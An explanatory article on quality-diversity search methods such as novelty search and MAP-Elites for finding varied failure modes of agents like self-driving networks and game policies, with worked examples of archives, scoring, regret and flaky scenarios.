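# Quality-diversity search for varied failure modes of agents

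## What quality-diversity search does for a tester

Quality-diversity search algorithms return many good solutions of different kinds, whereas an ordinary optimiser returns the single best solution it can find. They come from evolutionary computation, which improves candidate solutions by changing them at random and keeping the better ones. The best known are novelty search and MAP-Elites. Roboticists used these algorithms early on to find different ways for a robot to walk. Testers have since used them to find varied failures in trained agents, such as driving networks and game-playing policies.

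Suppose a tester uses a driving simulator and a road generator to test a neural network that steers a car. She runs an ordinary optimiser, which takes the road on which the car strayed furthest from its lane, alters it slightly, keeps the change if the car strays further, and repeats. By morning she has a hundred roads on which the car leaves its lane, but they all show the same failure, in which the car runs wide at one kind of hairpin. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021), which presents a test generator for image classifiers and self-driving cars, regards such repetition as a waste of computing time. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers should look for varied failures instead of as many as possible, because developers learn more from them about the range of wrong decisions the agent can make.

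In this example, the system under test is the steering network, which stays fixed while the search changes the road. A scenario is one road together with the drive it produces. The oracle is the rule that separates a pass from a failure, here whether the centre of the car has left the lane. Because the oracle gives only a pass or a failure, an optimiser can't use it to choose between two roads on which the car passed. The tester therefore adds a failure score, a number that rises as the car comes closer to failing. Zohdinasab and colleagues take half the lane width, subtract the car's distance from the lane centre, and search for roads that minimise the smallest value during the drive. The equivalent failure score is the car's greatest distance from the lane centre during the drive. In a lane four metres wide, any score above 2.0 metres is a failure.

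An ordinary optimiser needs only that, but quality-diversity search also needs a descriptor, which is a measured property of the scenario or of the agent's behaviour that determines whether two scenarios count as different. The examples here are the number of turns in the road and the radius of its tightest bend, both of which Zohdinasab and colleagues used.

Drawing roads at random would also avoid the hundred identical hairpins, but random scenarios vary less than one might expect. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) illustrates this with objects in a room. If a program places many objects at random, the average distance between them is nearly the same every time, and very crowded or very scattered rooms practically never appear. Random drawing also ignores the failure score, so it doesn't adjust near misses to turn them into crashes.

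### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, present an algorithm that drops the score entirely and rewards a candidate only for being unlike what the search has already seen. The rest is an ordinary evolutionary loop of selection and random change. The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance, in descriptor space, to its k nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

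In a simple example, the number of turns is the only descriptor, k is 2, and the search has already produced roads with 1, 2, 2 and 3 turns. A new road with 2 turns is at distance 0 from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0. A road with 8 turns is at distances 5 and 6 from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 5.5. If a candidate's novelty exceeds a set threshold, the candidate enters a permanent archive. The neighbours come from both this archive and the current population, so candidates in a region that earned a high reward early in the search earn little once the archive holds many similar ones. The archive also makes the search less likely to return to where it began.

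Lehman and Stanley gave up the objective because a score can lead a search the wrong way, a problem they call deception. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze whose dead ends lie close to the goal. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing near the goal. The other, called novelty search, rewarded them for finishing where no robot had finished before. On the harder maze, novelty search solved the task in 39 of 40 runs. The search that rewarded closeness solved it in 3, no better than random selection, which solved it in 4. On an easier maze, both methods succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, while the other search needed about 56,000.

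The maze is a somewhat favorable case for the method, because the descriptor is the robot's final position, and a search that keeps producing new final positions must eventually reach the goal. *Quality Diversity* (2016), a paper that set out a common framework for the field, calls such a descriptor aligned with quality and notes that most published applications lack this alignment. The tester's descriptors lack it too, since a road with an unusual number of turns won't necessarily make the car crash.

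Novelty search is still useful in testing. Mazouni and colleagues consider it for cases where the tester has a pass-or-fail verdict but no good measure of how close a run came to failure. The search then spreads across the descriptor space while the oracle checks each run. But when two similar roads both cause a failure, novelty search does not select for the worse one.

### MAP-Elites

Lehman and Stanley soon reintroduced the score in novelty search with local competition, where a candidate competes on performance only against its nearest neighbours in descriptor space. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced a simpler algorithm for the same purpose, MAP-Elites (short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). It cuts the range of each descriptor into intervals, which divides descriptor space into a grid of cells. The archive keeps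 only the highest-scoring solution found so far in each cell, called the cell's elite.

The search starts from a batch of random roads, which the tester simulates and places in their cells. It then repeats five steps until the budget runs out:

1. Pick one of the filled cells at random, each with equal probability, and copy its elite.
2. Mutate the copy, for instance by shifting some of the points that fix the shape of the road.
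3. Run the system under test on the new road, and record its failure score and descriptors.
4. Use the descriptors to find the cell to which the new road belongs.
5. If the cell is empty, store the road there. If it already has an elite, keep whichever of the two scores higher and discard the other.

The last step of this loop produces variety without measuring novelty. A harmless road is kept if its cell is empty, and no road in another cell can replace it, even one that causes a terrible crash. This step also takes little computation, because each new road is compared only with the current occupant of its cell, while novelty search has to find the nearest neighbours of every candidate.

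*Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) gives the usual formal definition of the goal. Write θ for a scenario, f(θ) for its failure score and m(θ) for its descriptors. The goal is to find, for every descriptor value s that some scenario can produce, a scenario with m(θ) = s and f(θ) as high as possible. Because the radius of a bend varies continuously, a full answer would contain infinitely many roads. In practice, the goal is therefore to find one scenario for each of M cells so that the sum f(θ₁) + f(θ₂) + … + f(θ_M) is as large as possible. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026) still uses this definition, though *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) drops the cells and discounts each solution by its distance from the behaviour in question.

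The sum treats all cells alike, so making a mild scenario half a metre worse counts as much as making the worst crash half a metre worse. A tester who cares only about the worst crash has no reason to value the two equally.

The tester could run a separate optimiser in every cell instead of one search for the whole grid, but only if she can build roads of each kind directly. She can do this with descriptors as simple as turns and radius, but not with those that come from the drive itself, such as how much the steering angle varies, because she learns their values only after the simulation. Even where separate searches are feasible, they may do worse. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found higher-scoring solutions in each cell than separate searches did. Their explanation is that a good solution for one cell often begins as a mutation of an elite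 in another.

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with a conventional evolutionary algorithm that pursued performance alone, giving both the same number of evaluations. The task was to evolve small neural networks that recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". Over 20 runs each, MAP-Elites covered more of the grid and also found the better single network, so searching broadly did not weaken its best result in this task. Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestry of four elites and found that the lineages had often passed through distant parts of the grid.

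That result deserves some caution, because the paper is labelled a preliminary draft and attributes the conventional algorithm's defeat to the deceptiveness of the retina problem. A broad search ought to win on deceptive problems. When following the failure score leads straight to the worst crash, giving every elite an equal chance of selection in the first step only slows the search. On a full grid of 25 by 25 cells, the elite with the worst failure is selected an average of once in 625 selections.

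### Eight roads on a small grid

A grid of nine cells is small enough to fill by hand. In this example, the columns group roads by number of turns (1–2, 3–4, and 5 or more), and the rows group them by tightest radius into gentle (above 60 metres), medium (30 to 60 metres) and sharp (below 30 metres). The failure score is the car's greatest distance from the lane centre in metres, and a score above 2.0 is a failure. The figures are illustrative.

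| Road | Origin | Turns | Tightest radius | Failure score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | random | 2 | 65 m | 0.4 | fills 1–2 turns, gentle |
| B | random | 4 | 45 m | 1.1 | fills 3–4 turns, medium |
| C | random | 3 | 40 m | 0.9 | discarded: same cell as B, lower score |
| D | mutation of B | 4 | 27 m | 2.3 (failure) | fills 3–4 turns, sharp |
| E | mutation of D | 4 | 22 m | 2.6 (failure) | replaces D |
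| F | mutation of A | 2 | 28 m | 1.7 | fills 1–2 turns, sharp |
| G | mutation of B | 5 | 38 m | 2.1 (failure) | fills 5 or more turns, medium |
| H | mutation of E | 3 | 24 m | 2.4 (failure) | discarded: same cell as E, lower score |

Road B is the one to watch. The car drives it safely, yet B is the parent of D and G, which both cause failures. An optimiser that always worked on the worst road so far would have moved from B to D and from D to E, and would then have gone on refining E. It would have had no occasion to return to B, and so would have missed G, a failure on a road without any sharp bend. At the end the archive looks like this:

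| | 1–2 turns | 3–4 turns | 5 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | A: 0.4 | empty | empty |
| Medium | empty | B: 1.1 | G: 2.1 (failure) |
| Sharp | F: 1.7 | E: 2.6 (failure) | empty |

Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution, here 5 of 9, or 56 per cent. Failure coverage is the share of cells that hold a failure, here 2 of 9, or 22 per cent. The search found four failures but kept only two. It discarded D and H because each shared a cell with the worse road E. If H had a different cause, the archive no longer has a record of it.

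An empty cell can mean that no such scenario exists or that the search failed to find one, as Mouret and Clune point out. Zohdinasab and colleagues require every road to fit inside a square of fixed size, and a rule like that may make a road with five gentle bends impossible. If so, Mouret and Clune would leave the cell out of the count, which would raise coverage to 5 of 8. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022) divides by all cells, whether or not they can be filled. A tester therefore needs to know which rule each paper follows before comparing their coverage figures.

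The QD-score is the sum of the elites' scores, with an empty cell counted as zero. Here it is 0.4 + 1.1 + 2.1 + 1.7 + 2.6 = 7.9. The sum makes sense only if no score is negative. If the tester had measured the car's distance beyond the edge of the lane, every score would be 2.0 lower, the safe roads would have negative scores, and the total would be −2.1, which is worse than the zero an empty archive would get. Shifting all scores upwards before adding them fixes this. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025), a paper on evolving robot bodies, subtracts the lowest score and then divides by the range.

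Even after the shift, an archive can have a high QD-score without containing any failures. Nine safe roads that each score 1.0 would fill the grid and total 9.0, more than the archive above with its two failures. An optimiser that used its whole budget on hairpins and reached 3.0 metres would fill one cell and total only 3.0, despite finding the worst crash of the three examples. A tester therefore needs failure coverage and the highest single score alongside the QD-score.

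Samuelsen and Glette (2018), in *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance*, separate the two measures that the QD-score combines, coverage and precision. Precision is the average score of the filled cells, which in the example is 7.9 divided by 5, or 1.58. They ran MAP-Elites on four simulated walking robots with mutations of different sizes. Larger mutations filled more cells, but the largest ones tended to lower the average quality. A tester who has chosen MAP-Elites over an optimiser therefore still has to choose between breadth and depth, for example when setting how far mutations move the points of a road.

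### From robot gaits to test scenarios

The field's early successes were collections of working solutions. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to build a map of about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot, scored by walking speed and arranged by the share of time each leg spent on the ground. When they broke or removed a leg, the robot tried gaits from the map and typically took about a minute to find one that worked. Pugh and colleagues introduced the name "quality diversity" in a 2015 conference paper and the QD-score in their longer *Quality Diversity* a year later.

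In the gait work, the task is fixed and the archive holds controllers. In testing, the policy is fixed and the archive holds scenarios, and the search favours scenarios in which the policy does badly. An early example, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), evolved images that look like nothing in particular but that trained networks classified as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) applied MAP-Elites to scenarios for a robot that shares control with a person, and DeepHyperion applied it to lane-keeping cars the following year. Mazouni and colleagues, who extended the method to policies trained by reinforcement learning, describe their work as the first to reformulate policy testing in this way, which is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper. In their version, the descriptors can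 still record how the agent behaves, because a fixed policy behaves differently in different scenarios. The search minimises the agent's accumulated reward. The archive also stores the oracle's verdict on each scenario, so the tester can filter out the passes when the search is over.

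## Specify the scenarios, the pass rule and the failure score

Before the search starts, the tester has to decide how to describe a scenario in numbers, which scenarios to forbid, when a run counts as a failure, and how to score each run. Mistakes here do more damage than in random testing because the search keeps whatever scores highest. If impossible roads and flukes score highly, they will fill the archive.

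### Scenario parameters and validity rules

Zohdinasab and colleagues describe a road as a list of points along its centre line. A mutation shifts some of the points, and a spline (a smooth curve through the points) turns the list back into a road. Everything else stays constant, including the lane width and the clear weather, so their search cannot find a failure caused by fog. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a road by the angle and length of each segment, so a road of five segments needs ten numbers.

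Traffic scenarios need a different description. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) divides the area around the tested car into nine positions and describes every other vehicle by a sequence of positions and speeds. A pair of language models generates the scenarios, but a quality-diversity search could mutate the same sequences.

Most parameter settings need checking before they reach the simulator. In DeepHyperion, a road must start and end at different points, fit inside a fixed square and not cross itself. If a mutation breaks one of these rules, the program mutates again until it has a valid road. These retries take almost no computing time compared with a simulated drive.

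Retrying works less well when a generative model produces the scenario, because these models often leave out something essential, such as the pot in a cooking task. When Nikolaidis and his collaborators generated video-game levels, they at first used validity as the score. He objects that the search can use many runs on invalid scenarios and that the tester may want to score something else. Their later method lets the search generate scenarios freely, then repairs each one with an optimiser that makes the smallest edit satisfying all the constraints.

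Some constraints exclude physically possible scenarios because of what the tester wants to learn. The language-model prompt in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) rules out crashes in which another vehicle hits the tested car from behind, because the test is meant to check whether the car brakes at a safe distance. The constraint is sensible for that purpose, but the test would miss any failure in which the car brakes hard for no reason and is hit from behind.

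### Mutating a model instead of pixels

A steering network receives camera images, so the tester could also mutate the images directly. Riccio and Tonella (2022) explain in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* why this tends to give unrealistic tests. A small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and only a tiny part of the possible pixel combinations is recognisable as anything. Changing pixels adds specks and patches that rarely occur unless the camera is broken. If the program instead stores the digit as a set of curves, moving a control point bends the stroke, and the result still looks like handwriting. Likewise, moving a control point of a road gives another road, while altered pixels in a camera frame may not correspond to any road.

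Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators, using 220 human assessors and two automated validators, which check how closely an image resembles the classifier's training data. On handwritten digits, the validators accepted 97 and 100 per cent of the images from DeepJanus, which moves the control points of curves. Each accepted 35 per cent of those from DeepXplore, which changes pixels. One validator accepted 37 per cent of the images from DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to pixels, and the other accepted 85 per cent. However, the human assessors accepted every DLFuzz image on which they agreed, since a digit with some noise on it is still readable. The evidence therefore favours changing curves over changing pixels when images must resemble the training data, but not when people only need to recognise the digit.

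The advantage also depends on a good model of the input. On photographs of house numbers, DeepJanus kept the digits' outlines but lost the colours and backgrounds, and the validators accepted at most 1 per cent of its images. People accepted 61 per cent, but only 9 per cent of the accepted images still showed the original digit. If a mutation turns a 5 into a 6 and the classifier outputs "6", the test records a failure even though the classifier is right.

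### The oracle and the graded scores

This problem doesn't arise with roads, because the car should stay in its lane on every valid road, no matter how the search has bent the road. The tester still has to define leaving the lane. A rule based on the centre of the car, like the one used so far, lets almost half of the car cross the line before the run fails.

A pass-or-fail verdict can't rank the roads the car passed, which may be all of them early in a search. If the car fails on one random road in a thousand, it will more likely than not pass the first 500. Several kinds of graded score are used instead, each with a different weakness.

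A safety margin measures how much room the agent had left. For a car keeping to its lane, the margin is a distance. For an image classifier, Zohdinasab and colleagues subtract the highest confidence in any wrong class from the confidence in the right class, so the margin is negative when the classifier is wrong. Margins are easy to interpret when the agent has only one requirement to meet. For driving in traffic, Ghazal and colleagues use four measures, including the smallest distance to another vehicle and the shortest estimated time to a collision, and add them up with fixed weights. The weights determine whether a fast pass at two metres counts as worse than a slow one at half a metre. Ghazal and colleagues separately record whether the agent passed or failed.

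Accumulated reward is convenient for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, since the training environment already computes it. With r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at each step, the total is usually

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is at most 1. A discount that helps in training can distort a test. If γ is 0.99, a penalty for a crash at step 300 counts for about a twentieth of the same penalty at the start, so the search will prefer early crashes to late ones. Low reward can also mean that the agent was merely slow.

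Nikolaidis describes searches for scenarios in which a human-robot team takes as long as possible to finish its task. The score, completion time, rises smoothly until the time limit, after which every unfinished run gets the same value. These unfinished runs count as failures, but the score can't guide the search among them, so the search needs another criterion for moving on to different scenarios.

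A language model's answer often has no useful distance or duration to measure, so testers may ask a second model, the judge, to rate how harmful or wrong the answer is. A rating guides the search better than a pass-or-fail verdict, but a search that maximises the rating will also collect answers that the judge rates too severely.

### Regret

Another problem with searching for low reward is that impossible scenarios score best, even though a tester learns nothing about an agent from its failure in them. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a program trained to build mazes in which an agent earned as little reward as possible. The program built mazes with unreachable goals.

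Regret compares the agent with what was achievable. If U(π, θ) is the reward that policy π earns in scenario θ, the regret of the system under test is

regret(π, θ) = max over all policies π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

The first term is the reward of the best possible policy in the same scenario. For example, a car might earn 10 points for reaching the end of the road, lose up to 1 point for lost time, and earn nothing if it leaves its lane.

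| Road | Car's reward | Best possible reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend too tight for any driver | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bend that a slower driver could take | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Easy road, finished slowly | 9.1 | 9.8 | 0.7 |

Low reward alone doesn't distinguish the first two roads. Using regret rules out the first, because even the best possible policy earns nothing there, so the agent's regret is zero.

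This only works if all failures earn about the same. Suppose the car instead earned one point for each tenth of the road it completed, and the impossible bend came after eight tenths. A car that left its lane after two tenths would have a regret of 6, although no policy could have finished. Making finishing worth far more than any partial progress fixes this. In a theorem about training, Dennis and colleagues require the gap between the worst success and the best failure to exceed the spread of rewards within either group. For a tester, this means that failing where success was possible always gives more regret than any other outcome. The best possible policy's reward is rarely known, so Dennis and colleagues train a second agent and use its reward as an estimate.

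Researchers who test driving systems often ask the simpler question of whether the car could have avoided the crash. But most of the studies covered by *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, did not consider it. In one study that counted every collision, some were the pedestrian's fault. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) calls a crash scenario interesting only if the car had a way to avoid the collision. Its results suggest that an ideal system could have avoided over 90 per cent of the generated accidents by acting about two seconds before impact.

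Ghazal and colleagues use a rougher rule. They call a collision avoidable if, at any moment they sampled in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance. They calculate that distance as v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres, where v is the speed in metres per second, which gives about 32 metres at 20 metres per second. By this rule, about 40 per cent of the collisions they generated were avoidable under one speed policy and about 80 per cent under another. They chose the thresholds themselves and call the result weak evidence of a correctable fault. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead compares the car with a skilled and attentive driver, but its estimates still depend strongly on which model of that driver it uses.

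### Scenarios that fail only sometimes

So far, each scenario has had one score, but a car may pass and then fail on the same road. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) traces such flakiness to the agent in one system, an elevator dispatcher that uses a randomised algorithm. In the other system, a small rover, the flakiness comes mostly from the simulation, through rounding errors, delayed messages and the order in which the computer schedules events.

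Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1 to 5 per cent of its driving tests flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and discarded them. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the scenarios run in CARLA, a driving simulator, were potentially flaky. Valle and colleagues cite another in which the share ranged from 4 to 68 per cent by one measure and reached 74 per cent by a second. These studies used different setups and definitions, so testers should measure the rate in their own simulator by running some scenarios many times.

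Suppose a road makes the car fail in 30 per cent of runs, and the tester runs each candidate four times and uses the share of failed runs as its score. The road fails all four times with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so about 8 in 1,000 such roads look like certain failures. But the archive keeps the best score in each cell, and if the search tries 100 such roads in one cell, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 56 per cent. No later road can beat that score. Even a road that really fails 80 per cent of the time can only tie with it, and has a 41 per cent chance of doing so.

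*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) treats each solution's score and descriptors as probability distributions. The goal is then an archive that maximizes the sum of expected scores, with each solution in the cell that matches its expected descriptors. MAP-Elites runs each solution once and never re-tests it, so it accumulates elites that got their places by luck. To measure the effect, Flageat and Cully re-ran every elite 512 times and used the median results to fill a corrected archive. Across four simulated robot tasks, MAP-Elites overstated its QD-score more than any method built to handle uncertainty. On one task, a walking robot, its corrected archive was worse than that of a version that generated only random solutions.

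The correction takes 320,000 runs for a full grid of 25 by 25 cells, or about 222 days on one machine if each run lasts a minute. The median also suits graded scores better than pass-or-fail verdicts. A road that fails 30 per cent of the time has a median verdict of "pass", so the tester should record its failure rate instead.

The simplest protection during the search is to run every new candidate several times and average the results, but this reduces the number of candidates the search can try. In *Extract-QD Framework*, Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) show that with 1,024 runs per generation and 32 runs per candidate, the search tries 32 new candidates instead of 1,024. Repetition can also hurt exploration. At 256 runs per generation, the smallest number Flageat and Cully tried, fixed repetition did no better than plain MAP-Elites on any task and worse on some. They suggest that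 it rejects unreliable early solutions that could have led to good ones. Nikolaidis argues that precise scores are often unnecessary early on because better scenarios will soon replace the first ones.

It therefore makes more sense to run newcomers once or twice and re-test those that enter the archive. One version, adaptive sampling, re-tests an elite whenever a newcomer challenges it and requires the newcomer to be run as many times as the elite. This avoids wasting runs, but each decision has to wait for the last, so the tester can't spread the work across many machines. Archive-sampling re-tests every elite in every generation, which is easy to run in parallel but impossible when the archive holds more solutions than the number of runs the budget allows. Deep-Grid stores several solutions per cell and lets any newcomer replace an old one without re-testing, so lucky solutions eventually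 drop out, but good ones may too. It did best on three of Flageat and Cully's four tasks but struggled on the hardest, which involved a four-legged robot.

Flageat, Huber and colleagues set aside a fixed quarter of the runs for re-testing, so a generation of 128 runs covers 96 new solutions and 32 elites. The program takes these elites out of the archive, adds the new results to their records, and lets them compete for a place again. Each cell keeps up to eight candidates in case its elite loses its place. This method did at least as well as the best alternative on every task they tried, and beat every alternative on the four-legged robot. When they added re-testing to a stronger search algorithm, it improved the corrected archive on all three tasks without any extra runs. A quarter is also a reasonable starting point for a tester, although these experiments all evolved robot controllers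 rather than searching for failures.

Testing differs from that work in two ways that affect the choice. Descriptors such as the number of turns stay the same in every run, so re-testing can lower a road's score but can't move the road to another cell. Descriptors of the car's behaviour vary from run to run, and Flageat and Cully note that MAP-Elites favours solutions with widely varying descriptors because they get into more cells.

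The second difference is what counts as a good solution. Someone choosing a gait wants one that works every time, and *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) presents a method for making the solutions in an archive more repeatable. For a tester, a road that causes a severe crash once in 50 runs may matter more than one that reliably makes the car drift over the line, but averaging ranks the crash road low. The tester can keep such roads by storing the worst outcome and the failure rate separately.

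An unreliable failure is also hard to debug, but shortening the scenario can help. Valle and colleagues repeatedly removed parts of a failing test, ran each shorter version multiple times, and kept it if it still produced the same failure. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because the removed parts had added randomness.

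## Choose the descriptors that make two failures different

Once the tester can trust each road's score, she still has to choose the descriptors, because they determine which roads compete with each other. Two failures in the same cell can't both stay in the archive, even if they differ greatly in ways the descriptors don't measure.

### Describing the scenario or the behaviour

Some descriptors measure how a run starts, such as where the ball is when a football-playing policy takes over. Others measure what the agent then does. For example, in Lunar Lander, a simulated task where a policy has to land a spacecraft on a pad, Mazouni and colleagues recorded the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground.

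A scenario descriptor such as the ball's position is the right choice if the tester wants to know where on the pitch the policy is weak. But it can't separate different mistakes that begin in the same place. If the goalkeeper misjudges a shot in one run and a defender passes into its own net in another, the archive keeps only the run with the higher failure score. The descriptor can also make one mistake look like many, because a policy that never covers the far post may concede from every part of the pitch.

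A behaviour descriptor separates a hard landing left of the pad from a soft one on the right, however the flight began. But it groups failures with different causes when the measured behaviour is the same. If two craft come down too fast, one because of a strong initial push and the other because the policy fired the wrong engine, they share a cell. Averaging loses even more information. For example, mean body angle is a common descriptor for walking robots, but it is the same for a robot that stays upright and one that rocks equally far forwards and backwards.

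The lander example shows why testers accept these problems. Mazouni and colleagues kept the terrain fixed, so each scenario was defined by two numbers describing the initial force on the craft. If those numbers were the descriptors, a tester wouldn't need a search. She could divide their range into 50 by 50 cells and cover them all with 2,500 runs, one per cell. The resulting map would show which initial forces lead to failure, but all the failures might be the same crash.

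She can use one descriptor of each kind, with the initial force on one axis and the landing speed on the other, to see whether a given force always leads to the same sort of landing. Some testers of driving software start from the labels people give to roads and look for measurements that match them.

### How many cells

With ten bins per axis, two descriptors give 100 cells, four give 10,000 and six give 1,000,000. A tester who can do only 5,000 runs would fill at most 0.5 per cent of the six-axis grid. Two scenarios would rarely compete for the same cell in a grid that empty, so the archive would keep almost every scenario and do little to steer the search towards failure.

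Bins that are too wide can put different failures in the same cell, so that one displaces another. On the nine-cell grid of roads described earlier, road H lost its place to road E because one column covered both three and four turns. Separate columns for three and four turns would have kept H in the grid.

A tester can choose the number of cells based on how many runs she has. If she has 5,000 runs and wants about 20 candidates to compete for each cell, she can use about 250 cells. That allows 16 bins on each of two axes, but only two or three on each of six. The runs won't spread evenly, as this calculation assumes, so some cells will get far more candidates than others.

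With Voronoi cells, the number of cells doesn't depend on the number of descriptors. The tester scatters a fixed number of centre points through descriptor space, and each scenario belongs to the nearest centre. *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure* (Feiden and Garcke, 2025) used 1,001 centres for descriptors with dozens or hundreds of dimensions, far too many for a grid. However, a thousand cells in six dimensions are about as coarse as a grid with three bins per axis. The centres also need to lie where the agent's behaviour can fall, and Feiden and Garcke point out that this requires some prior idea of what behaviour to expect. When they described each run by more than ten snapshots, coverage soon dropped, and eventually the best score did too.

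Another option is an unstructured archive like the one in novelty search, which uses a distance threshold instead of cells. A grid can count bends of 29.9 and 30.1 metres as different but bends of 30.1 and 59 metres as the same. An unstructured archive avoids this problem, but the tester has to choose the threshold. Mazouni and colleagues set it at 0.9 on one task and 0.005 on two others, after a preliminary study. An unstructured archive also has no fixed number of cells from which to calculate coverage, so they sorted the results of every method into a common grid afterwards. Some newer algorithms search high-dimensional descriptor spaces directly, but a cell with forty coordinates is still hard to read.

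### An experiment on three simulated tasks

Mazouni and colleagues tested one trained policy on each of three tasks. They fixed all the randomness, so each scenario produced exactly one run.

| Task | What the scenario sets | What counts as a failure | Descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | initial force on the craft | crashing or leaving the screen | horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact |
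| Bipedal Walker | 15 stretches of ground, each flat or with a pit, steps or a stump | the robot's body hitting the ground | distance relative to the goal and body angle, averaged over the run |
| Taxi | positions of taxi, passenger and destination on a map of 18 by 13 squares | a collision or an illegal action, such as dropping off a passenger from an empty taxi | number of actions before the pick-up and from there to the drop-off |

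The experiment compared novelty search and MAP-Elites, which started from 1,000 random scenarios, with random testing and MDPFuzz. MDPFuzz is a policy-testing tool that mutates scenarios and uses a statistical model to favour those that produce unfamiliar sequences of states. Each method had 5,000 runs, and the whole experiment was repeated with ten random seeds. The common grid had 50 by 50 cells, or one for every two runs. The figures below are differences from random testing.

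| | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults, MAP-Elites | up to 206% more | 30% more | up to 12% more |
| Faults, novelty search | up to 152% more | 56% more | 23% fewer |
| Faults, MDPFuzz | about the same | 17% more | 27% fewer |
| Failing cells, MAP-Elites | 189% more | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Failing cells, novelty search | 138% more | no clear difference | no clear difference |
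| Failing cells, MDPFuzz | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Mazouni and colleagues conclude that quality-diversity search finds more diverse faults without needing more runs. They measure diversity by the number of failing cells, and by that measure the conclusion holds on one task out of three. On Bipedal Walker, both quality-diversity algorithms found considerably more faults than random testing but not noticeably more failing cells. Even on Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found about 3.1 times as many faults as random testing in about 2.9 times as many cells. The number of failing cells per fault was therefore about the same, and most of the gain in variety may have come from finding more faults.

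The comparison with MDPFuzz also deserves less weight than it first seems to. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, that the tool usually did better with its model of unfamiliar states switched off. None of the four methods was an ordinary optimiser that pursued only the lowest reward, so the experiment can't show how many failures, or how severe a failure, a tester gives up by searching broadly.

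To see how much the choice of descriptors mattered, Mazouni and colleagues repeated the Bipedal Walker test with three more pairs, drawn from measurements such as the force on the joints, the angle and speed of the hips, and how often both feet left the ground. Novelty search was very sensitive to the choice. With one pair it found about 20 per cent fewer faults than random testing, and with another about 90 per cent more. MAP-Elites found more faults than random testing with every one of the four pairs, by 11.5 to 30 per cent.

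Their explanation is that MAP-Elites keeps mutating its elites, which already have low reward, so the search moves towards failure even when the descriptors have little to do with failing. Novelty search rewards only novelty in the descriptors, so it finds many failures if the descriptors happen to vary with the causes of failure, and otherwise uses up its runs on harmless variety. A tester rarely knows beforehand whether they do, so MAP-Elites is the safer choice whenever she has a usable failure score. But all four pairs tested were sensible and designed by hand for this robot, so the experiment doesn't show how MAP-Elites would do with a really poor pair.

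### Many cells and one crash

Counting failing cells favours MAP-Elites, because the algorithm is designed to fill the same grid that the tester counts. Mazouni and colleagues so added a measure that doesn't depend on the descriptors. For each failed run, they calculated the average distance from its final state to the three nearest final states of other failed runs. On Lunar Lander this distance was up to 30 per cent smaller than with random testing, and the quality-diversity algorithms did worst. They had filled nearly three times as many failing cells, but their failures ended in more similar states.

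They suggest that this happened because the descriptors record the lander's first contact with the ground, and a lander can touch down safely beside the pad and still have to glide across to it. The policy may have touched down in many different places, which filled many cells, and then often hit the same edge of the terrain on its way to the pad. If so, a developer who treated each archive entry as a separate problem would count the same edge dozens of times. MDPFuzz showed the reverse pattern, with final states about 10 per cent further apart but touchdowns in similar places.

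The larger number of failures may account for part of the fall. If three times as many points cover the same flat area, each lies about 42 per cent closer to its neighbours, though the effect is weaker in more dimensions. The Taxi results fit this explanation, since the two methods that found the fewest faults, MDPFuzz and novelty search, had the most widely spread failures. But the number of failures can't fully explain the Taxi results, because every method had the same number of runs, and MDPFuzz's final states were still about 40 per cent further apart when passes and failures were counted together.

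Either way, the tester could have spotted the problem by re-sorting the same runs by where the craft ended up. She needs no new simulations for this if she stored the full record of every failed run, including those that lost their place in the archive. If most failures then fall into a few cells, the final position belongs among the descriptors for the next search.

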